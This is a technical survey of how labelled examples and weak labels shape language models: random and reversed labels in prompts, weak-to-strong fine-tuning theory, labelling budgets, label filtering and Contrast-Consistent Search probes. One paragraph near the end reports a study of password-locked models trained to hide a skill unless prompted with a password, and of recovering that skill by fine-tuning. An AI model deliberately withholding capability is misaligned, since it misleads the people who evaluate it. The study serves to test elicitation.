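- Once the concept is fixed, the text before a line break is nearly independent of the text after it. A constant c₁, at most 1, measures how nearly.
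- Under every concept, every token always has a probability above some c₂, so a strange-looking prompt is never impossible.
- Every concept has a prior of at least c₃.

They also need the best label to beat the alternatives by a clear margin, and the concepts to differ enough. The quantity Δ is the average evidence that one example provides against the closest rival (the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two concepts), and it has to exceed 8 ln(1/(c₁c₂)). With examples of T tokens, the rival's likelihood falls below a fraction ε of the target's, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of examples k reaches

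$$k \;\ge\; \max\left\{\frac{16\,T^2\,\ln(1/\delta)\,\ln^2(1/c_2)}{\Delta^2},\;\; \frac{2\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\Delta-8\ln\frac{1}{c_1c_2}}\right\}$$

Predictions are correct only if ε is small enough to overcome the prior. The bound depends on ε only through its logarithm, so a rare concept requires few extra examples, as in the earlier formula with ln(1/P*).

Wies and colleagues prove that the bound holds even if the labels in the prompt are randomly flipped. In their setup the label is a single token, and no token has a probability below c₂, so a label can contribute at most ln(1/c₂) of evidence on average. The condition on Δ requires more than eight times that from each example, so at least seven eighths of the evidence must come from the input, and flipping the labels cannot cancel it. The examples only shift weight among concepts from pretraining, and the pairing of inputs with labels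 hardly matters, so they conclude that prompting is "more about identifying the task than about learning it".

This conclusion has demanding requirements. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, c₂ is at most 1/50,000, so each example must carry more than 125 bits that separate the target from its nearest rival. If each example has 50 tokens and carries 144 such bits, the bound requires about 1,400 examples to keep the chance of failure at 5 per cent. The bound shows that the number of examples needed is finite and grows reasonably, but it doesn't explain why 16 examples often work.

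A bigger limit is that all four ways of sorting mathematics solutions in the earlier table (correctness, length, confident tone, and what a hurried marker would accept) can apply to the same solutions. The inputs then provide no evidence for one over another, and random labels alone cannot satisfy the condition on Δ. Examples with random labels can therefore indicate that the task is marking mathematics, but whether the model marks for correctness or length depends on its prior, the instructions and the label words.

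The Bayesian account also depends on which concepts the model is choosing among. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on mixtures of simple tasks, such as guessing the proportions of coloured balls in an urn. The networks behaved like a Bayesian reasoner that considered either only the tasks it had met in training or the whole family those tasks came from. More varied training favoured the second strategy, while longer training could push a network back to the first. A formula that weighs each strategy's fit against its complexity predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly. These results come from toy settings, but they suggest that "already represents the concept" can mean either that the model met the task itself or that it learned a family containing it.

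### Random labels in practice

Min and colleagues ran the large experiment with real models, using six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters. They used each model in two ways. The "direct" method computes the probability of each label given the input, and the "channel" method computes the probability of the input given each label. Counting each combination as a model makes 12. The tests covered 26 datasets, of which 16 were classification tasks, such as sentiment and hate speech, and 10 were multiple-choice tasks. Because of cost, the two largest models were tested on only six of the datasets. Each prompt had 16 examples, with either correct labels or labels that the researchers drew at random from the task's own label set.

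Replacing the correct labels in a prompt with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. In most settings, both kinds of prompt clearly beat a prompt without examples.

They then made every label wrong. On a two-way task, a model that learns from the pairing of inputs and labels should do much worse with these labels than with random ones, because labels that are always wrong carry as much information as labels that are always right, but about the reversed concept. Yet all-wrong labels preserved 92 per cent of the gain from examples for MetaICL on classification, all of it for MetaICL on multiple choice, and 97 per cent for GPT-J on multiple choice. MetaICL is a version of GPT-2 with extra training on prompts that contain examples, and GPT-J is an open model with 6 billion parameters. Only GPT-J on classification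 lost a noticeable amount, nearly 10 per cent, and even there all-wrong labels beat having no examples.

To find out what information the examples did provide, Min and colleagues removed one component of them at a time. In one dataset, the inputs are financial news sentences, such as a report that a newspaper's circulation revenue rose in Finland, and the labels are "positive", "neutral" and "negative".

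| What the examples contain | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Task inputs, random labels from the task's set | 0 to 5 points below golden labels |
| Unrelated sentences from a news corpus, with the task's label words | A further 3 to 16 points lower in most settings |
| Task inputs, with random English words as labels | A further 5 to 16 points lower for direct models, 0 to 2 for channel models |
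| Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | About as good as no examples, or worse |

The inputs, the label words and the layout each contribute, and the layout matters most in combination with the other two. With the direct version of MetaICL, unrelated sentences paired with random label words kept 95 per cent of the classification gain from correctly labelled examples, but a list of the label words alone kept very little. The paired prompt shows the model that an answer comes next and what answers look like. Using more than eight examples made little difference, whether the labels were correct or random, as one would expect if the examples only identify the task.

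Some of these results are weaker than they look. Several direct models did no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets even with correct labels, so they had little accuracy to lose when the labels became random. The averages also hide exceptions, such as a drop of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on the financial sentences and clear drops on some hate-speech datasets. Random labels can also carry a little information about the task as a whole. Drawing them in the true proportions of the classes instead of equally reduced the drop for one version of GPT-J from 5.0 points to 3.5.

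### Larger models read the labels

Most of that evidence comes from models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, and the pattern changes with size. Pan and colleagues compared golden labels, random labels, and abstract labels such as numbers across 16 datasets and three model families, removing the task instructions in the abstract case. With random labels, the smallest GPT-3, at about 350 million parameters, scored around 10 points above chance after eight examples. Gains of this kind did not grow with larger models or more examples. With abstract labels, accuracy rose steeply with both. The gap between golden and random labels, negligible in small models, therefore grew in large ones.

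A model may need very little information to learn abstract labels if it sorts the reviews by sentiment as usual and then checks which number accompanied the positive ones. With two labels, that check requires one bit. Pan and colleagues allow for this possibility, and *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (2024) argues that learning abstract labels may not be a truly new ability, because models can do it in these two steps.

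A model that represents sentiment should also need only one bit to learn reversed labels, because it only has to learn that "positive" now means negative. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed some or all of the labels in prompts with 16 examples per class. They left the test labels unchanged, so a model that fully adopted the reversal would score well below 50 per cent. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 per cent with correct labels to 22.5 per cent with all labels reversed. Smaller models' scores barely changed, and those of the original GPT-3 models fell no lower than chance.

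Simple Bayesian updating does not easily explain how the small models behave. If a model assumed that labels in prompts are right nine times in ten, each reversed label would multiply the odds in favour of the reversed concept by nine, and 32 of them would multiply the odds by about 10³⁰, which would overwhelm almost any prior. If the model instead assumed that labels are right only 55 per cent of the time, the same 32 labels would multiply the odds by about 600, which would not overcome a prior of a thousand to one against the reversed concept. So either small models treat the labels in a prompt as barely more reliable than chance, or they don't weigh evidence in this way at all. Either way, a prompt may contain one bit of information that the model doesn't act on.

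Training after pretraining also changes how much a model follows the labels in its prompt. With fully reversed labels, the accuracy of Google's PaLM models fell to as low as 31 per cent, but versions of PaLM trained further to follow instructions never did worse than guessing. Wei and colleagues conclude that this training strengthens a model's reliance on what the label words normally mean. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training on examples labelled with arbitrary symbols restored some of the ability to follow reversed labels.

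Wrong labels seem to disrupt newer small models more easily. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) gave eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters up to eight examples with correct or reversed labels. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 69.5 per cent accuracy across eight tasks without examples, 79.3 with eight correct ones and 52.8 with eight reversed ones. On one collection of film reviews, eight reversed examples cut its accuracy from 90.4 per cent to 47.4, about the level of guessing. They cancelled what the model knew but did not make it follow the reversed labels. The paper's headline measure is zero everywhere because it counts answers that match both the true label and its reverse, which is impossible, so only the accuracies are informative. On judging whether two questions are duplicates, even reversed labels raised accuracy from 40.6 to 71.6 per cent,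 against 78.4 with correct ones. Most of that improvement cannot have come from pairing the examples with the right labels.

High accuracy doesn't prove that a model has settled on exactly the intended concept. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) built artificial rules, such as requiring certain levels of certain attributes, and gave four models 100 or 200 labelled examples of each, checking that only one rule could fit them all. The models often labelled new cases well, but when asked for the rule they tended to include irrelevant attributes and allow too many levels. Stating a rule is harder than using one, so these answers may understate what the models had found. The same errors would also appear if a model had adopted a similar rule that gives the same answer on nearly every input.

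### A preference that appears only with examples

Reversing labels can also measure a prior. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, for a concept that models had probably encountered only in text. While a model read a sentence, they altered its activations with either dropout, which sets a random share of them to zero and scales up the rest, or Gaussian noise, which adds a small random number to each. Then they asked the model which one they had used. According to the developers' reports, none of the eight models tested had undergone either during training.

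Without examples, only two models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B, became more accurate as both kinds of disturbance grew stronger. Even for these models, the wording of the answer options had a large effect. Qwen3-32B nearly always answered "dropout", so it identified the strongest noise only 14.5 per cent of the time. When the options were "masking" and "jitter" instead, its accuracy on noise was 86.7 per cent.

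Fornasiere and colleagues then put labelled examples in the prompt, and in some runs they consistently swapped the names of the two disturbances. Swapped names distinguish the disturbances as well as correct ones do, so a model with no bias towards the correct names should learn equally well from both. Qwen3-32B learned better from the correct names for most disturbance strengths. When the names were "X" and "Y", swapping them made much less difference, and which version did better depended on which disturbance was stronger.

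Without examples, Gemma4-31B's accuracy often fell as the disturbance got stronger, which gives no sign that it connected the words with the right disturbance. When given examples, however, it too learned better from the correct names, in a pattern like Qwen3-32B's but much weaker. The researchers suggest that examples may expose a prior towards the correct names that is too weak to affect answers on its own. If so, a model's failure when simply asked is poor evidence that it lacks a concept, and comparing how well it learns from correct and swapped labels is a better test.

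### Why random labels work on some tasks and fail on others

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested random labels on the datasets that Wen and colleagues had used for unsupervised elicitation. They used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model for the GSM8K math solutions and the 70-billion-parameter one for the other datasets. The results differed sharply between tasks.

| Task | Random labels against no examples | Random labels against golden labels |
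|---|---|---|
| Alpaca: which of two responses to a request is better | Clearly better after one example | Within 1 point |
| GSM8K: whether a mathematics solution is correct | About 10 points better with four examples | Stalls near 61 per cent, against 68 |
| Author gender: which of two blog posts a man more likely wrote | Worse than the roughly 75 per cent without examples | Golden labels reach about 78 per cent |

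On a fourth dataset, TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers to misleading questions are true, four examples with random labels added about 13 points.

On Alpaca, a single example with a random label worked about as well as many examples with golden labels. The model evidently already favoured the intended concept, so it didn't need correct labels, but it did need some indication of how to answer. Formatting details that seem trivial can matter this much. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the prompts from the original experiments ended with a stray space. Llama usually attaches a space to the start of the next word, so after a separate space it tends to predict a number. Removing the space helped a little when the prompt had no examples and more when it had randomly labelled ones.

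On GSM8K the examples again supplied the format, which raised the model's accuracy from near chance to 61 per cent. Correct labels added another seven points. The golden prompts contained 16 labels, which carry at most 16 bits. Those bits plausibly specified a choice that the inputs can't determine, such as whether to accept a solution with a wrong step but the right final number, though Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test this directly. Labelling the examples with the model's own predictions also raised the score, although gaining much took at least two rounds. That improvement is consistent with some of the missing information already being in the model.

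The author-gender task differs because the model could already follow the format without examples. It scored about 75 per cent that way, and even golden labels added only three points. Random labels could therefore add almost nothing, but they could still lower accuracy, because about half of them contradict the model's own predictions. The signs of an author's gender in a blog post are also faint, so a run of contradictory labels may be enough to move the model away from its initial interpretation of the task. Model size alone can't be the reason, since the same 70-billion-parameter model did well with random labels on Alpaca.

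This suggests a rough rule that randomly labelled examples help to the extent that the format was holding the model back, and hurt to the extent that the model follows the labels. A model's score without examples indicates the first, and its response to reversed labels indicates the second. The rule comes from only a few tasks, and Shrivastava and colleagues warn that all of theirs are unusually favorable, because the data were roughly balanced, every example had an objectively right answer, and no other prevalent feature was more salient than the truth.

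## Fine-tuning on many weak labels or a few good ones

A few-shot prompt holds too few labels for nearly random ones to provide much information, but fine-tuning can use hundreds of thousands. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, studied a teacher whose labels get closer and closer to coin flips. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that a student trained only on those labels can approach perfect accuracy, even though its representation would allow it to copy the teacher exactly.

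### A teacher whose labels are close to guesses

In their model, an input is a long list of independent numbers, each drawn from a bell curve (a Gaussian) centred on zero. The correct label is the sign of one number, x₁, and the rest are irrelevant. The student receives all the numbers, while the teacher receives only some, including x₁. The two also receive the numbers on different scales, which stand for the representations that two language models acquired in pretraining.

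The student has d numbers, or features, per input. A small group of s features, including x₁, has high variance, meaning that their values spread widely, and the others have low variance. Wu and Sahai write these quantities as powers of n, the number of correct labels the teacher learns from:

$$d=n^{p},\qquad s=n^{r},\qquad a=n^{-q}$$

Here a is the share of the total variance in the high-variance group. Since p is greater than 1, there are more features than labels. The teacher has the same two kinds of features, with its own exponents p_w, q_w and r_w.

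The teacher first fits its n correct labels. It then labels m = nᵘ new inputs, with u greater than 1, and the student fits those labels. Each model learns a weighted sum of its features and answers with the sign of that sum. With more features than labels, infinitely many weighted sums fit every training label. Both models use the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which gradient descent, the usual training procedure, reaches when the weights start at zero. The student therefore also fits all the teacher's mistakes.

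In an original example calculated from these definitions, n is 10,000, p = 2, r = 0.25 and q = 1.15. The student then has 100 million features, ten of which have about 250 times the variance of the others. The teacher has the same r and q but p_w = 1.41, which gives it about 440,000 features, and its ten high-variance ones have only 1.1 times the variance of the rest. Its representation therefore contains x₁ but barely sets it apart. After fitting 10,000 correct labels, this teacher gets about 54 per cent of new inputs right. A student that fits 160,000 of the teacher's labels gets about 70 per cent right.

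The accuracy of either model depends on one ratio:

$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac12+\tfrac1\pi\arctan\!\left(\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}}\right)$$

The signal is how strongly the model's weighted sum responds to x₁, and the noise is how strongly it responds to everything else. Because the teacher's labels agree with the sign of x₁ slightly more often than not, the student's weight on x₁ grows in proportion to m, while the weights on irrelevant features grow only by chance, in proportion to √m. Because x₁ has high variance, it both gets a larger weight and takes larger values, so the student's response to it is 250 times what it would be if x₁ were an ordinary feature. The student fits the wrong labels with tiny weights spread over millions of ordinary features, and the effects of those weights mostly cancel on a new input, which statisticians call benign overfitting.

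Wu and Sahai prove that, as n grows, the student's error goes to zero if

$$u \;>\; q_w+r_w-\min\{\,1-r,\;\;p+1-2(q+r)\,\}$$

and to one half if u is below that threshold. Meanwhile the teacher's accuracy falls to 50 per cent if p_w + 1 is less than 2(q_w + r_w). The sum q + r is larger when the high-variance features stand out less, so the student needs more weak labels if x₁ is faint in either model's representation.

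In the example the threshold is u = 1.2, or about 63,000 weak labels. With correct labels it would be 0.8, or about 1,600, so the student needs roughly 40 times as many weak labels as correct ones. The theorem describes a limit, and at n = 10,000 there is no sudden change at 63,000 labels. Wu and Sahai also saw gradual improvement when they simulated teachers with 50 correct labels and students with between 50 and about 160 weak ones. Students that learned from the same number of correct labels always did better. Students that averaged the examples of each class, which resembles stopping training early, also always did better than those that fitted every label.

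### What stands in for the pretrained prior

The high variance of x₁ in the student's features corresponds to the pretrained prior. Nothing marks x₁ as relevant, but the student can easily express a rule based on it, and training favours rules that are easy to express. Picking one of ten features and its sign takes about 4.3 bits, compared with about 27.6 for one of 100 million. The labels are still needed to find the ten features. Principal component analysis, the standard way to find high-variance directions, can't find them from unlabelled inputs in the range the theorem covers.

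The theorem's setting is far from a real language model, whose activations are not Gaussian. Fine-tuning matches the theory only when it changes the weights so little that the network behaves like a linear model on fixed features. A linear probe on a model's activations is a closer fit. The theorem also assumes that the true labels depend on exactly one high-variance direction. Wu and Sahai argue that if they depend on several, the student's accuracy levels off below 100 per cent, which is nearer to what experiments show. Most importantly, the teacher's mistakes must not follow a direction that the student favours.

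Wu and Sahai expect a different outcome when that last assumption fails. If the direction the teacher has wrongly learned has low variance in the teacher's features but moderate variance in the student's, they expect the student to imitate the teacher once it has enough weak labels, though they haven't proved this. Labels from a hurried marker carry the same risk.

A student can still avoid copying mistakes that follow a pattern. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) explain how in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by looking at neighbouring inputs, such as paraphrases.

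 Suppose a group of inputs with wrong labels has many neighbours with right labels. A student that usually gives neighbours the same answer can't copy the mistakes without also contradicting the teacher on inputs the teacher got right. Fitting the labels as well as possible then means ignoring some of the mistakes. Formally, Lang and colleagues require that any sizeable set U of wrongly labelled inputs B has neighbours N(U) that make up a proportionally larger share of the correctly labelled inputs A:

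$$P(N(U)\mid A) \;>\; c\,P(U\mid B)$$

The larger c is, the more it costs the student to copy a mistake.

One example is a rule that labels a document positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A model trained on these labels that only counts words can reproduce the rule by learning those two words, but it then has to guess on documents that contain neither. A linear classifier that reads SentenceBERT representations, which place sentences of similar meaning close together, was more accurate than the rule on documents the rule covered and did reasonably well on the rest. Both models were trained on the same labels, so the improvement came from the representation.

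*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends Wu and Sahai's result to a general condition on the teacher's and student's representations. Even a student that fits every weak label can do well if the teacher's features miss little of what the student's main features capture about the right answers. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes a result for simple two-layer networks in which training must stop early for a student much wider than its teacher to surpass it.

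### Spending a labelling budget

In experiments with real language models, Mallen and Belrose set a price for each kind of label and looked for the best mix to buy at each budget. A correct label costs a notional $1, and a weak label costs $0.10 in the main experiments. The weak labels come from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, and the student is the base version of Llama-3 8B, which has 16 times as many parameters. The student trains first on the weak labels and then on the correct ones. Each stage ends when the student's score on held-out labels stops improving, and those held-out labels count towards the budget.

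Across five yes-or-no tasks, including science questions and everyday reasoning, the best purchase depended on the budget. Up to $64, it was weak labels only. Between $256 and $512 it was a mixture, and from $1,024 it was correct labels only. The next table gives average accuracy on three of the tasks. Its last column shows what the best purchase contained, which was the same for both methods.

| Budget | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with two examples in each prompt | Weak labels as a share of all labels bought |
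|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 63% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 75% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 84% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 88% | 0% |

The figures vary by one to three points between runs, and by seven for the two-example method at $17. At $257, 90 per cent of the labels were weak, and about half the money was spent on each kind. At $1,025, only about $40 was spent on weak labels.

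If a weak labeller's errors were random, Shannon's formula implies that each of its labels would carry a tenth of a bit at about 68 per cent accuracy. Ten such labels would then match one correct label, and the two kinds would be equally good value if a correct label cost ten times as much. This ratio would be the same at every budget, so a buyer with $17 should choose the same kind of label as a buyer with $4,097. In this experiment, however, the better choice changed with the budget, probably because the small model's errors follow a pattern. A few hundred of its labels are enough to show the student roughly what the task is, and further labels mainly teach the student the small model's mistakes. Labels from a larger model, Qwen-1.5 4B, were good enough to make the mixed regime less pronounced.

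The budgets leave out the 8,000 correct labels used to train the small model on each task, which would cost $8,000 at the experiment's prices. Leaving them out is reasonable if the small model stands for a cheap human labeller who already understands the task. But the weak labels carry information from those correct ones, so the 70 per cent at $65 does not show that a task needs only $65 worth of correct labelling.

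The two examples in each prompt raised accuracy by up to five points, at a budget of $65. Mallen and Belrose think the examples make the task more salient to the model. Accuracy hardly depended on whether the labels in the prompt were weak or correct, which fits the findings on random labels in prompts, but it depended a lot on the quality of the fine-tuning labels. Prompting without fine-tuning was the best option only at the smallest budgets. It reached 58 per cent at $5 and stayed there at larger budgets. The label words in those prompts were "0" and "1", so they gave the model no hint about the task.

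Mallen and Belrose also tried buying correct labels for the inputs where the student was least certain after its weak training. This should help for the same reason that labels help most on inputs where the remaining concepts disagree. The gain was small, from 77 to 79 per cent at a budget of $257, with none at the other budgets.

Larger models needed far fewer labels. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the weak labels were 70.2 per cent accurate. Even 1,024 correct examples did not reliably elicit Llama-3 8B's knowledge, while 256 elicited most of Llama-3 70B's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92 per cent with ten, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted. This result is harder to interpret, because the model had already had further training after pretraining and the service may use its own methods.

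Mallen and Belrose argue that their fine-tuning elicits knowledge more than it teaches, since a few dozen or a few hundred question-answer pairs improve answers to unrelated questions. However, the knowledge these tasks need may be unusually easy to elicit, as it may be in Burns and colleagues' tests. Mallen and Belrose also did not test whether the same trade-off between label quantity and quality holds for a user who needs 99 per cent accuracy.

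The same trade-off appears with human labels. *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) compared training on 1,497 tweets labelled by people with training on tweets labelled by a language model. With equal numbers of tweets, four classifiers scored 2.9 to 3.3 points higher on F1, a measure lowered by both missed tweets and false alarms, when trained on the human labels. Using 11,451 machine labels, nearly eight times as many, narrowed the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points. The machine labels cost less than $0.70 in total, so for many users the remaining gap would not justify the human labelling.

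A small number of correct examples can bring out a skill that a model's earlier training discourages it from showing. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. On tasks that call for a long answer, fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration often recovered most of the hidden skill on prompts without the password. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, and poor demonstrations from a weaker model recovered only part of the skill, however many were used.

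### Choosing which weak labels to keep

Another way to improve weak labels is to discard the bad ones. In June 2026, *Trust Functions* reported a method in which the teacher first answers questions whose correct answers are known. A small neural network learns to use the teacher's internal activity, at the last word or word-piece it writes, to predict whether each answer is right. The network then scores the teacher's answers to new, unlabeled questions, and the student trains only on the highest-scoring answers.

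The researchers tested this on general-knowledge questions, competition mathematics and chess puzzles. In the table, the students with weak labels trained on as many examples as those with correct labels.

| Task and student | Teacher | Student before training | After random weak labels | After trusted weak labels | After correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
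| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 6.9% | 0.0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2-13B | 28.5% | 0.0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

On general knowledge, the filter contributed little. A random selection of answers from a teacher that was right about half the time already gave the student 87 per cent of the improvement that correct labels gave. The student already knew most of the answers, scoring 79.4 per cent without training. This high starting score also inflates the performance gap recovered, the measure Burns and colleagues introduced. It compares the student with its teacher, so the untrained student would already have recovered 78 per cent of the gap. *Trust Functions* avoids this problem by measuring improvement over the untrained student.

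The gains in chess were larger, and two further experiments help to explain them. The filter tended to choose easier puzzles, so the researchers tested a random selection of puzzles matched to the same difficulty. These puzzles helped the smaller students but not the larger ones. Qwen3-14B reached 35.9 per cent accuracy with them, against 38.1 with an ordinary random selection. The researchers then kept the filter's puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions, which changed 4.7 per cent of the labels. Accuracy was 43.6 per cent, slightly below the 44.1 with the teacher's moves but above the 39.9 that the student reached with correct labels on other puzzles. Most of the advantage therefore came from which puzzles the filter picked. Where the teacher's move and the official solution differed, a chess engine often preferred the teacher's, so the official solutions are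 not always the best moves.

The student can then become the next teacher. When the researchers started from Qwen3-0.6B and moved up one model size at a time, Qwen3-14B reached 48.2 per cent, compared with 44.1 per cent when it learned directly from the smallest model. With the OLMo2 models, the filter left a large gap to the results with correct labels, so it does not always come close to matching them.

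The filter learned from labelled questions, using MMLU for general knowledge and a collection of easier problems for mathematics. The filter trained on MMLU worked on five other sets of multiple-choice questions without new labels. The filter did much worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. A user therefore needs correct labels on some task of the same form, though not on the task of interest. Choosing how strict the filter should be may need a few more labels. In one test, the researchers used a small labelled sample to set a threshold that kept 16 per cent of the teacher's answers, and fewer than one in ten of those were wrong.

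### Judging a supervisor by what the student inherits

Filtering treats a label as valuable if it is likely to be right. Li and Cai, in November 2026, showed that accuracy can be the wrong thing to look at when several weak supervisors are available. Their student is a linear model on a fixed representation. They split a supervisor's error e into a part Pe that the student can represent and a remainder Qe that it can't. For squared error,

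$$\text{supervisor's error}=\|Pe\|^2+\|Qe\|^2,\qquad \text{student's error}=A+\|Pe\|^2$$

Here A is the part of the truth that the student can't represent, so even perfect labels would leave an error of A. The student inherits all of Pe and none of Qe, so it improves on its supervisor if Qe is larger than A.

In one example, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5. A student that learns from the first group has an error of 3, but a student that learns from the second has an error of 6, worse than the average supervisor. The groups differ only in whether their largest errors lie in a direction the student can represent. A less accurate labeller can therefore be the better choice. A labeller who favours confident solutions passes that preference on to a language model that represents confidence, while mistakes that match nothing the model represents largely disappear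 in training.

The same reasoning applies to a user who combines several supervisors and gives the more accurate ones more weight. Li and Cai prove that the student's avoidable error can then be any number of times larger than with the best weights. In simulations, the rank correlation between supervisors' accuracy and their value to the student was only 0.34 when the supervisors' errors had structure, compared with 0.70 when the errors pointed equally in all directions.

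Unlabelled data can't show how best to weight the weak supervisors, because two cases with different best weights can look identical without correct labels. Relatively few correct labels are enough to choose the weights, however. With n correct labels and k supervisors, the extra error from choosing the weights imperfectly is at most about (k − 1)σ²/n, where σ² reflects the variation in the labels. This bound doesn't depend on how many features the student has, so weighting five supervisors takes about as many correct labels for a student with 4,000 features as for one with a million. Teaching the student the task from correct labels alone could take far more. The weak supervisors aren't worth using if the user has enough correct labels to train the student directly, or if no mixture of the supervisors comes close to the truth.

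These results all assume squared error and a student that is linear in its labels, so they apply to probes, but only to an approximation of fine-tuning. The experiments use synthetic data, and Li and Cai leave open whether accuracy and value diverge this much among real supervisors.

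## Finding truth inside a model without labels

A student model trained on weak labels learns whichever of the labeller's mistakes it can represent. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method meant to avoid this by using no labels. CCS works on a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it reads a text. It looks for a direction in those numbers that behaves as truth should, given that exactly one of a statement and its opposite is true.

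### Pairs of opposite statements

CCS turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of them is true, but the method uses no label to indicate which. The researcher runs the model on both and records the activations φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻) at the last word or word-piece of each.

The most obvious difference between the two sets of activations is the final word. To remove it, the method subtracts from each activation the average for its own set:

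$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+)=\phi(x_i^+)-\mu^+,\qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-)=\phi(x_i^-)-\mu^-$$

In an invented example, each activation has only two numbers. The first is 5 after "Yes" and −5 after "No", and the second is 1 after a true statement and −1 after a false one.

| Statement | Activation | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | (5, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Are cats mammals? No | (−5, −1) | (0, −1) |
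| Is 22 + 59 = 237? Yes | (5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? No | (−5, 1) | (0, 1) |

The averages are (5, 0) and (−5, 0), so subtracting them removes the effect of the final word and leaves the effect of truth. This works here only because the right answer to one question is "Yes" and to the other is "No". Burns, Ye and colleagues balanced their datasets in this way, which requires labels.

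A linear probe then turns each activation into a probability that the statement is true. It multiplies the activation by a list of weights θ, adds a constant b, and squashes the result to between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function σ:

$$p(x)=\sigma\!\left(\theta^\top\tilde\phi(x)+b\right)$$

Training chooses θ and b to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\underbrace{\big[p(x_i^+)-(1-p(x_i^-))\big]^2}_{\text{consistency}}+\underbrace{\min\{p(x_i^+),\,p(x_i^-)\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}\Big)$$

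The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the confidence term penalizes the probe unless one of the two probabilities is close to zero.

With θ = (0, 3) and b = 0, the probe gives the two statements about cats probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. The consistency term is zero and the confidence term is 0.0022, so the loss is 0.0022. A probe that always answers 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, and one that gives 0.95 to both statements has a loss of 1.71. To answer a question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and checks whether the result is above one half.

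### What it achieved in 2022

Burns, Ye and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets of up to 1,000 questions each, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense reasoning. They trained each probe from ten random starting points and kept the version with the lowest loss, a choice that needs no labels. Their averages leave out T0, whose training had included most of the test tasks.

CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time. The models' direct answers were right 62.8 per cent of the time, or 67.2 per cent after an adjustment that made each model give both answers equally often. The accuracy of CCS also varied less between prompt wordings, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, against 6.1 for the adjusted direct answers. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7 per cent accuracy.

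Another test began the prompt with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. One model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent accuracy when answering directly, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. This fits the idea that a model's activations can retain information that its answers don't show. However, the absurd answers barely reduced most other models' accuracy, and a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect on UnifiedQA, so the prefix may simply have confused it.

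The direction was often easy to find, sometimes from a single unlabelled pair, though results varied a lot between datasets. A simpler method did nearly as well, reaching 70.1 per cent accuracy without using the logic of truth. It takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most, their top principal component. On these tasks, truth was often the most salient difference between the two statements in a pair.

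### The missing bit

In the example with cats, θ = (0, −3) has the same loss as θ = (0, 3) and gives the opposite answer to every question. The loss separates the statements into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues scored both ways of labelling the groups on each test set and reported the higher score. This supplies the missing bit of label information, and it also slightly raises the score expected from chance. On 400 test questions, a probe that guesses at random will score about 52 per cent on average if the experimenter keeps the better labelling.

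A few correct labels could be enough to show which of the probe's two groups is the true one, but the number needed depends on the probe's accuracy. By this report's calculation, 95 per cent confidence takes about 20 randomly chosen labels if the probe separates the groups with 67 per cent accuracy, and about 750 at 53 per cent.

Burns, Ye and colleagues suggested a way to tell, without labels, which of a probe's two groups contains the true statements. If the probe puts two statements in different groups, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement and joining them with "or" makes a true one. The group in which the probe puts the "and" statement should be the false one. They presented this only as possible in principle. It requires a model that can compute whether combined statements are true, and it can't help if the two groups reflect something other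 than truth.

In practice, researchers still use labels to decide whether to flip the scores of a probe trained without them. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements that language models generate, uses training labels this way for its CCS probe.

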